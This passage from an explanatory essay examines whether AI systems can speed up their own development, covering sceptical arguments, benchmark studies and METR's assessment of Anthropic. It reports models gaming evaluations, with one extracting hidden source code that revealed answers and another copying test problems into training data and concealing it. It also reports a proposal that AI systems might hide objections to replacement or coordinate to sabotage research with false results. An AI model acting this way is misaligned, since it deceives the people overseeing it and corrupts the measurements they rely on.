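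The economist Joshua Gans had reached a similar conclusion seven years earlier with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The model describes a "jungle" economy, in which any agent can take everything that a weaker agent holds. An AI with the goal of making paper clips starts with no strength. Gans assumes that it can gain strength only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining strength. That specialist would put every resource it could seize, including the paper-clip AI's, into becoming stronger. The paper-clip AI would end up making no clips, so it never switches the specialist on.

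AI research still goes ahead in Gans's model, though, because the paper-clip AI switches on a research specialist, which cannot seize anything and so can be kept under control. Gans's result is therefore about AI systems taking power, and is compatible with very fast technical progress. It also fails if a system can rewrite itself while keeping its original goal, and Gans leaves open whether that is possible. Salib considers Gans's assumptions too contestable and builds his own case without them.

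The best reply to Salib is that a company does not need a model's agreement to train the next one. He grants that people could push AI past human level themselves, and that they might build narrow research tools with no awareness of their own goals. AI companies already do something close to this. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, under human supervision. Salib noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the risk argument, even as it applies to AI systems building other AI systems, but was not yet good at AI research. The two abilities therefore seem to have arrived in the order he expected, but without the pause he predicted. This does not refute his prediction, because it depends heavily on AI systems having a say in the matter, and so far they have had little.

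Companies would also retrain or replace a model that avoided research on its successors. Over time, this would favour systems that do not mind being replaced, or that hide their objection. Salib suggests that a few highly capable systems could still coordinate, perhaps by inspecting one another's code, and then sabotage human research by corrupting data, planting bugs and producing false results. He presents this as AI possibly saving people from themselves, but a refusal strong enough to stop a determined company would also be a loss of control, which is one of the harms people fear from self-improvement.

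Some improvements carry little risk for the system that makes them. A system could use better tools, make small changes and test each one, or create copies that delete themselves after a single task. Salib answers part of this by pointing out that even a large increase in speed could alter a system's priorities. But a system could still choose to improve itself if it judged that risk smaller than the risk of failing at its goal without the improvement.

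Salib's argument therefore gives reason to think an AI system is less likely to decide by itself to become superintelligent. It has little bearing on a self-improvement loop that a company sets up and pays for.

### Slow change outside the laboratory

A different argument is that AI may improve quickly, but the world will not change as fast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they are not predicting a small effect. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

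They distinguish four stages between an invention and its economic effects: better models, products built on them, early use, and the reorganisation of work around the technology. Their key premise is that reorganising work takes decades, however fast models improve. They also hold that many important goals depend on things outside the computer, so a more capable model does not by itself have more power to change the world.

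*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) uses factories as an example of delay. Owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came after about 40 years, when they had reorganised factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. Medicine has a different kind of delay. Trials of a new treatment can require thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and a better AI model does not make patients' bodies respond sooner.

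Narayanan also offers evidence on why adoption lags. His team tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years, on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Ordinary benchmarks give the same score to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and one that fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A company can give the first agent the tasks it always completes, but the second is hard to use without supervision.

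One reply is that AI companies can adopt their own tools at once. A feedback loop inside a company needs only one adopter, the company itself, which built the technology, knows its weaknesses and does not have to wait for a regulator or a supplier. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that Claude went from writing a few percent of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it in about 15 months. Engineers there now merge roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that such figures probably overstate the gain, but factories took decades to change as much.

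Narayanan responds with an estimate that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work before coding agents. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing, integrating and taking responsibility for it. If AI eliminated the coding and debugging time and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's figures, he adds that many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. He also warns that individual researchers can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, especially if they all use the same models and their ideas become more alike.

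This answer shifts the argument from slow diffusion to bottlenecks inside research, a claim that only measurements inside AI companies can settle. The diffusion argument does not apply to the feedback loop, because the loop does not depend on hospitals, law firms or factories adopting AI.

Slow diffusion limits some of the possible harm. Sudden mass unemployment requires employers to adopt AI quickly, and Narayanan gives good reasons to think most won't. Slow diffusion offers much less protection against a system that acts over the internet without anyone adopting it, or a company that keeps its best model for itself. Here Narayanan relies on people choosing not to let AI systems own and run companies, which he considers dystopian even if the systems are well aligned. He thinks preventing this will take hard political work. He is describing how to avoid the danger, which gives little reason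 to expect it to be small.

O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the usual slow pattern. In the 2026 keynote, however, he calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives self-improvement as an example of what might cause one. He does not expect self-improvement to cause one, but he no longer rules it out by definition.

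### Whether current systems can have the necessary ideas

Some sceptics think AI systems will fail at research before adoption becomes a concern. Large language models learn mostly by finding patterns in text that people have already written, and the sceptics argue that this makes the models bad at producing the new concepts that AI needs to keep improving. If so, automated research will use up the available ideas and slow down until people supply more.

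Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, is the best-known scientist with this view. He argues that large language models are not a route to human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not give a system a working model of the physical world or the ability to plan with it. He believes machines can get there with a different design. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Zittrain contrasts people who see current systems as matching patterns in what came before with those who think these systems have absorbed enough human ideas to design and test many new kinds of AI quickly, including kinds that look nothing like themselves. If the second group is right, a language model might help to find the design that LeCun thinks is missing.

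In Narayanan's more specific version of the objection, AI does best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody has a clear test for creativity. He suggests that people, unlike current AI systems, can rework their mental picture of a problem while they think about it, which is why sleeping on a hard question can help. He calls these ideas hypotheses that need testing.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Eryk Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers. The agents managed the engineering, but they kept following approaches that had plainly failed and made poor use of feedback. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews that years of attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. In the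 same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, replied that companies are now much closer to such leaps. He pointed to the growing share of research that AI does at Anthropic. That share could grow without AI having better ideas.

Other results make it hard for sceptics to maintain flatly that these systems cannot produce anything new. In the Anthropic project on supervising stronger models with weaker ones, two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while Claude agents working for a combined 800 hours came close to solving the problem, according to Business Standard. The project tested invention only within limits that people had set. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) points out that designing new algorithms looked like one of the safer jobs in AI research until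 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began doing it. Narayanan allows that there may be counterexamples to his view in narrow areas of mathematics, such as the open problems left by Paul Erdős.

The argument's second premise, that AI needs new concepts to keep improving, is weaker than it looks. Narayanan thinks automated research could greatly improve the speed and efficiency of AI in the near future, because such gains are easy to check. Efficiency is what the standard equation for the feedback loop measures, so a long series of small, checkable gains could produce the acceleration it describes without new concepts. But efficiency gains of a given kind eventually run out, so it is unknown whether the series would be long enough.

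People could also keep supplying the concepts. If AI did everything else, researchers would spend all their time on concepts, and progress could still speed up until it was limited by how fast they came up with ideas. So the objection is strong against the claim that AI could improve itself without people, but fairly weak against the claim that research could speed up greatly with people still involved.

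### Who the "self" is

Salvaggio doubts that a "self" is doing the improving. He argues that an improvement loop needs a signal that shows whether a change made the system better, and that an automatic signal replaces a person's judgement. Such signals exist for code and mathematics, and Salvaggio accepts that training on checkable answers has made models much better at both. In his view, this does not show that they have gained the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Someone also has to change the signal when it stops being useful, and he thinks that models cannot yet generate equally good signals for every part of their own design.

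Salvaggio's other premise is that a loop needs variety. The agents in a group are often copies of one model with the same training and habits, so they may converge on similar tasks and ideas if left to themselves. He compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the sound loops until only noise is left.

If closed loops degrade, as Salvaggio argues, AI systems cannot improve without regular input from outside. But AI research is not as closed as a microphone and its loudspeaker. When an agent changes a training method to make a program run faster, an experiment can show whether it worked, whatever the agent expected. Keeping enough variety is also a practical problem, which a company can address by combining different models, and Salvaggio does not call the task impossible. His argument is strongest on choosing what to measure, because an experiment can show that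 a model scores higher on a test but not whether the test measures anything worthwhile.

The question about the "self" also applies beyond the model's design. People choose the goals of the research, companies organise it, and investors pay for the chips, so the whole process could be described as a company using its earlier products to get better at making a product. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an OpenAI employee, uses the term "weak recursion" for a technology that is an important input to its own production. The essay describes AI systems controlling the development of their successors, with little human oversight, as a real but much narrower risk.

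If this is only a point about words, it does not affect the acceleration. The feedback exists if each new model helps the company produce the next one faster, whether the thing improving itself is called Claude or Anthropic.

As a claim about causes, however, it could undermine the evidence. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the public report. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, some sceptics responded that spending on compute seems to drive Anthropic's progress and is growing even faster. If they are right, the doubling would come mostly from higher spending, whereas on METR's estimate AI is already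 responsible for much of it, whatever the "self" is called. A test could settle this by holding staff and compute fixed, giving researchers a newer model and measuring how much faster they make progress, but no outsider can run it.

### Which claims the arguments put in doubt

All of these arguments are compatible with AI speeding up some AI research. Narayanan's point about the rest of an engineer's work comes closest to contradicting this, because it implies that the overall gain is much smaller than the share of AI-written code suggests.

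The claim that the speed-up is self-reinforcing is the most disputed. Salib gives a reason to doubt it when AI systems decide whether to continue. LeCun's objection applies when only the AI supplies ideas, and Salvaggio's applies when no people supply judgement or variety. All three therefore count mainly against fully autonomous self-improvement, and much less against self-improvement in which people still take part.

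The diffusion argument and Gans's model both bear on whether the result of self-improvement is dangerous. Gans's model allows research to accelerate but predicts that AI systems will not create rivals able to seize power. None of these writers shows that rules made now would be useless. Salib supports careful regulation of AI and wants it to concentrate on other risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Narayanan thinks a fully closed loop would be a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses.

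A sceptic might combine Salib's argument with LeCun's and say that AI systems either lack the understanding to do the research or understand enough to see the danger and decline. This leaves out systems that can do the research well enough and carry out the instructions they get. AI companies are trying to build such systems, so the case for a low probability depends on how well they can do research in practice.

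## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

When an AI company reports a good result, outsiders can rarely tell how much of it came from the AI system rather than the staff who guided it. In a controlled test, researchers fix the task, the time and the hardware in advance, let the AI system work, and compare its results with what people have achieved. The tasks are smaller and tidier than real research, so success in a test may not carry over to a company's daily work.

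### Time horizons and their ceiling

The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon, which is shorter.

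A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, not how long a model can work unattended. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The professionals had little background on each task, so their times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project.

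In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95% range) | 80% time horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
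| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon more than doubled, but the 80% time horizon rose by less than half. METR considers the two long-run trends very similar, and the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance. Still, a company needs high reliability to hand over research without checking every result, and the best of these models has an 80% time horizon of little more than an hour.

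METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. Both rates are fast, though the exact figures changed in March when METR corrected an error in its calculations. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When the January update enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to random variation between runs.

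To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails, and it is running out of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) had a further problem measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, the 50% time horizon is 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the figure exceeds 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 hours to more than a year. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust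 measurement.

Time horizons are therefore good evidence that models improved quickly up to early 2026, but they cannot show whether progress has sped up or slowed since. They also cover software work in general, so they give little evidence about which parts of AI research a model can do.

### Training a model without help

Post-training turns a raw language model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do this alone. Each agent got a small raw model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one high-end chip, but no starter code or training data. The agents could use any method except training on the test questions or submitting a different model. The experiment used four raw models and seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, use of software tools,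 creative writing and health advice.

The raw models scored 7.5% on average, and the versions that their own developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. Part of the agent's gain over the raw models was probably superficial, because raw models often give the right answer in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their score to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by fixing such problems, and thought getting from there to 50% would be much harder.

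In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2% on the same tests. The model closed about two thirds of the gap between the raw models and the developers' versions, up from about a third for the best agent in March.

The models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained did better than the developers' versions at calling software functions (94% against 85%), but worse at creative writing (26% against 70%) and competition mathematics (7.5% against 29%). The comparison is unfair to both sides. Developers can use thousands of chip-hours for post-training, but they need a model that is good at everything, while the agent can train for one test at a time.

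Agents seem to be better at carrying out a method than at choosing one. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) covers 1,338 runs, which averaged about four rounds of training and fourteen evaluations each. Agents reliably completed the whole process and improved on the raw model in all seven tests, so there was little left to gain from better execution. But Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Agents often rewrote their training script several times, sometimes up to ten, while keeping the same basic method.

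*TrainExplorer* tried to correct this habit by giving agents a library of more than 300 research papers from which to pick strategies, and by allowing only one change per experiment so that each change's effect was visible. With the same model, GLM-5.2, the score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, and agents switched strategy about four times as often. Better software around a model can therefore make up for some of its poor judgement, although in this case people diagnosed the problem and designed the remedy.

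### Beating systems that people built

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) covers more stages of AI development and compares agents with human-built systems on the same hardware. Eleven agents attempted six tasks, and on five of them at least one agent beat the human-built system. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent on each of the tasks shown.

| Task | Measure | Human-built system | Claude Opus 5.5 |
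|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (first training on a large body of text) | Error in predicting text; lower is better | OLMo 2: 14.17 | 12.77 |
| Mid-training (further training before post-training) | Test score | PRISM: 0.175 | 0.319 |
| Post-training | Test score | Miles: 0.539 | 0.533 |
| Running a model for users | Dollars earned per chip-hour | SGLang: 8.18 | 11.52 |
| Building the software that lets a model act as an agent | Test score | Claude Code: 0.438 | 0.468 |

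The difference in post-training is too small to be meaningful, so agents roughly match the human-built system here, while on PostTrainBench they are still well behind. This is probably partly because developers used far more computing power for their official models than any agent had on PostTrainBench.

OLMo 2 and SGLang are public, so an agent can study them and read later work that improves on them. Beating them therefore does not show that an agent could beat a leading company's private methods. Most agents also lost to the human-built systems on most tasks. But the best results were cheap, with about $425 in API fees for using Opus 5.5.

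The largest gains come from speeding up existing code. Anthropic asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a model. By the company's figures, Claude made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In a 2025 study that Rank and colleagues cite, the best agents achieved only 46% of the speed-up that people had found on a comparable task, even with hints. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, and engineers have already optimised the code for large training runs, so the 52-fold figure does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

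### Whole papers

Writing a research paper involves more open-ended choices, such as which question to ask and whether the results answer it. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Lu and colleagues described the system in *Nature* in March 2026.

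This shows that the steps can run from start to finish without a person doing the research. It is weaker evidence that the research was good, because workshops generally accept work too preliminary for the main conference, and reviewers do not usually repeat the experiments.

The experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio describes was a harder test because the agents could not look up the answers and the papers' original authors judged the work. The agents did the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such research, but they show that an agent can carry out every technical step of a project and still fail to convince the researchers who know the problem best.

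Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models with weaker ones had a much better outcome, but its agents had a score showing how close they were to a solution. The agents working on the unpublished papers had to decide for themselves which results were worth pursuing.

### Trials with working programmers

A randomised trial can measure whether AI helps people do their normal work. METR ran one in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they already knew. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes the design. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI tools. Because the programmers made their estimates before this decision, any general tendency to be too optimistic affected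 both groups of tasks equally.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. METR checked several other explanations for the slowdown, such as programmers trying especially hard when they had to work without AI, and found no support for them. The most common tools in the trial ran on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate how much AI helps them.

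METR later repeated the trial with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February concludes that these models speed programmers up materially, but that the method no longer gives a reliable figure. Some programmers refused to take part, or left out particular tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. If a programmer leaves out a job that AI would cut from five hours to one, the trial loses the kind of task on which AI saves the most time, so the measured gain is too small.

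The second problem is that programmers now run several agents at once. If three agents work on three jobs in one afternoon, it is unclear how much of the programmer's time each job took. METR is looking at other methods, including automatically analyzing coding agents' records. For now, the trials support the claim that AI speeds up programming, but they do not show by how much.

Writing code faster is also less useful if maintainers reject the code. Whitfill and colleagues at METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would not merge many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check whether a model has fixed a software problem. Maintainers also care whether a change is readable and fits the rest of the project, which such tests do not measure.

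### Why a reliable score makes such a difference

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found the same pattern in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as optimising code, finding security flaws and rebuilding a complex program without seeing its source. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement or understanding how an opponent would react. In separate work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests did.

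An automatic score helps an unreliable agent because the agent can try repeatedly and use the score to find an attempt that worked. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Without a score, a person has to read all ten attempts, or the agent has to recognise good work by itself.

Real attempts are not fully independent, which limits this advantage. METR found that a GPT-5 agent working on tasks close to its time horizon succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the mixed group. This may be why a habit such as sticking to one training method hurts results so much, since ten attempts with the same unsuitable method are likely to fail for the same reason.

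AI systems show better judgement on some tasks, though. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. If that holds more widely, companies could use models to choose research ideas as well as test them. But these studies cover only part of what researchers mean by judgement, because predicting whether a given idea will work is easier to score than coming up with the idea or deciding whether the question matters.

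### How close the tests come to a closed loop

In a closed loop, where AI systems improve themselves without people, the systems would have to do everything the testers did in these experiments. On PostTrainBench, people chose the target, wrote the rules and set up another model to catch cheating. The systems would also have to decide what their successors needed to be good at and how to measure it. None of the successes above came from a test of all these abilities together.

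Cheating makes this harder. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original PostTrainBench study, also broke the rules most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems into its training data and renamed functions in a way that hid the copying. When Rank and colleagues' checking system caught a violation, they replaced the agent's score with the raw model's. In a closed loop, no person would make that correction. Each new model could score higher than the last without being any better at research, so the loop would appear to accelerate even if progress had stalled.

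Errors would also build up over a long project. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of success and nobody catches mistakes, the chance that all ten go right is 11%. Agents can avoid much of this when they can test each step, as they often can when optimising code, but they have more trouble when faults are hard to find. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve, though the researchers may need hours or days.

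The tests are also much shorter than real AI development. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one chip to work on a small model, while a company's main training run can occupy many chips for three months. A poor strategy that wastes a few hours in the test would lose a company months in a full training run. Companies therefore have a strong reason to keep people in charge of the largest decisions even after agents become good at the smaller ones.

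On this evidence, a fully closed loop is unlikely with the systems tested so far. METR likewise did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's assessment before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A partly closed loop, in which people set the goals and check the results, is much more plausible, because agents can already improve training code and some training methods with little help. How much such a loop speeds up AI progress depends on how much of a company's research has a score that agents can safely pursue.

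The case against a closed loop could weaken quickly, because it rests on failures that may be temporary. The best PostTrainBench score from a general-purpose agent rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026. So low scores in one generation of models are poor evidence about the next. It is harder to predict how fast the failures in judgement will shrink, because researchers have measured them in only a few studies and have no long series of results.

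## Measurements from inside AI companies

Measuring how much AI speeds up AI development requires data from inside the companies, such as the scores of unreleased models and the amount of compute used for training. CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later, but it adds that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

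Until November 2026, nearly all measurements from inside AI companies came from the companies' own announcements. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which drew on eleven weeks of access to internal records, is the best evidence so far on the speed of a real feedback loop.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's best-known figures, such as the 80% of merged code that Claude writes, measure who does the work. In its R&D Automation Index, published in September, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

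The index measures Claude's share of the work, not the company's speed. If it counted hours of human work, and Claude did its 26% instantly while staff moved on to the remaining 74%, the company would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so some of the increase could reflect how those models rate Claude's contribution.

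OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. So the system often needs help with tasks much shorter than those in OpenAI's definition.

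### From more code to faster research

Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise in the code its staff merge per day almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that human review has already become the bottleneck.

The eightfold increase in code may still be some evidence about research speed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much more productive a researcher must be to produce that much more code. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding and every result requires a fixed amount of code. Even if coding became instant, she could only double her output, so she would write at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase would mean that she now uses more code for each result, perhaps running extra experiments where she once had to think a problem through.

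Economists often assume that one input can partly replace another in this way. In the simplest version, code and other work are equally important and research output rises with the square root of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research. If coding mattered only half as much as the other work, eight times the code would double the research. In every standard model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled it.

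Kwa's result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. One reader of his note replied that, in their experience of product development, a team can test more ideas when code is easier to produce, but it finds good ones about as often as before. In that case, most of the extra code would have little value. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa. He says that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

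His estimate is also for individual researchers, and a whole company may gain much less because its researchers share chips and wait for the same training runs. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

### What METR examined and found

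For its assessment, METR measured whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and then looked for the cause, rather than adding up time saved on individual tasks. Its staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published the result on 5 November.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's summary of the data METR received. The data included benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also read internal documents about autonomous research by AI and interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding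 Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

The scores of unreleased models were especially important because a company's best model may be months ahead of the one it sells. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

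METR tracked progress using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR also gives a broader judgement that includes evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also accounts for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

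METR considers such an acceleration surprising. Progress depends partly on compute, and research has diminishing returns, so doubling the overall pace would probably take a much larger increase in inputs other than compute. Members of the team still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

### How the estimate depends on the method

The central figure changes considerably with the choice of data and method.

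| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index, including the newest unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, without those models | 1.7 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

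According to Infobae, METR says the figure rises from 1.7 to 1.9 when it includes models Anthropic has not yet released. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that argument harder to maintain, but outsiders cannot test them.

The result also depends on the starting date. When Anthropic analysed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it tried different dates for the change in pace. The index had grown 1.86 times as fast since Claude Opus 4.5 as before it, and 4.28 times as fast when the dividing point was Opus 4.6, about two months later. The second figure is higher because the period after Opus 4.6 contained little besides the jump to Mythos Preview. METR's estimate is steadier than either of these because it uses a year of data, but that is still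 a short period and covers few models.

Lorica reports the spread of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods and the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR's analysis includes other companies' models. The drop may mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals. If so, Anthropic may have better AI assistance, or it may have caught up in areas where others were ahead, which would not require a feedback loop. Either way, 1.4 is a better starting point than 1.9 for estimating how fast the whole field is speeding up.

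The lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration. Most of the other estimates are well above that, so some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but its size is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace could have causes other than AI assistance, such as more chips, more staff or a few good ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, since training compute kept growing but its growth did not speed up. This addresses part of the objection that Anthropic's progress only reflects rising spending on compute. However, the compute that researchers use for experiments could also have helped, and METR's finding does not cover it.

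METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in the pace of progress, not 80% of all progress. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the earlier pace. AI would account for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

This figure is rough because the 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80% describes October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so AI's average contribution over the year was smaller. The overall pace is also uncertain. With the same 80% share, the ends of its 95% interval give 1.4 and 2.4 times, and the estimate that includes other companies' models gives 1.3.

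Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's central estimate of 1.7 is consistent with this. But an overall acceleration of 2.25, which is well within METR's interval, would put AI's contribution at 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading the assessment that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

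The comparison is also inexact because METR measured the pace against 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's risk report compared research with and without AI. AI already gave some help in 2024 and 2025, so its effect would be somewhat larger than 1.7 if measured against research with no AI. The difference is probably small if METR's 2025 trial, which found that AI slowed programmers down, is representative of that period.

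### Assistance, surveys and the strength of the loop

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

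The doubled pace came from a loop that still includes people, so a policymaker who waits for full autonomy before considering the risk could miss a large acceleration.

Staff surveys produced much higher figures. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in October that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 gave a figure about half as high, according to The Indian Express. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little thought. Even accurate answers would describe individual work and not the pace of the whole company.

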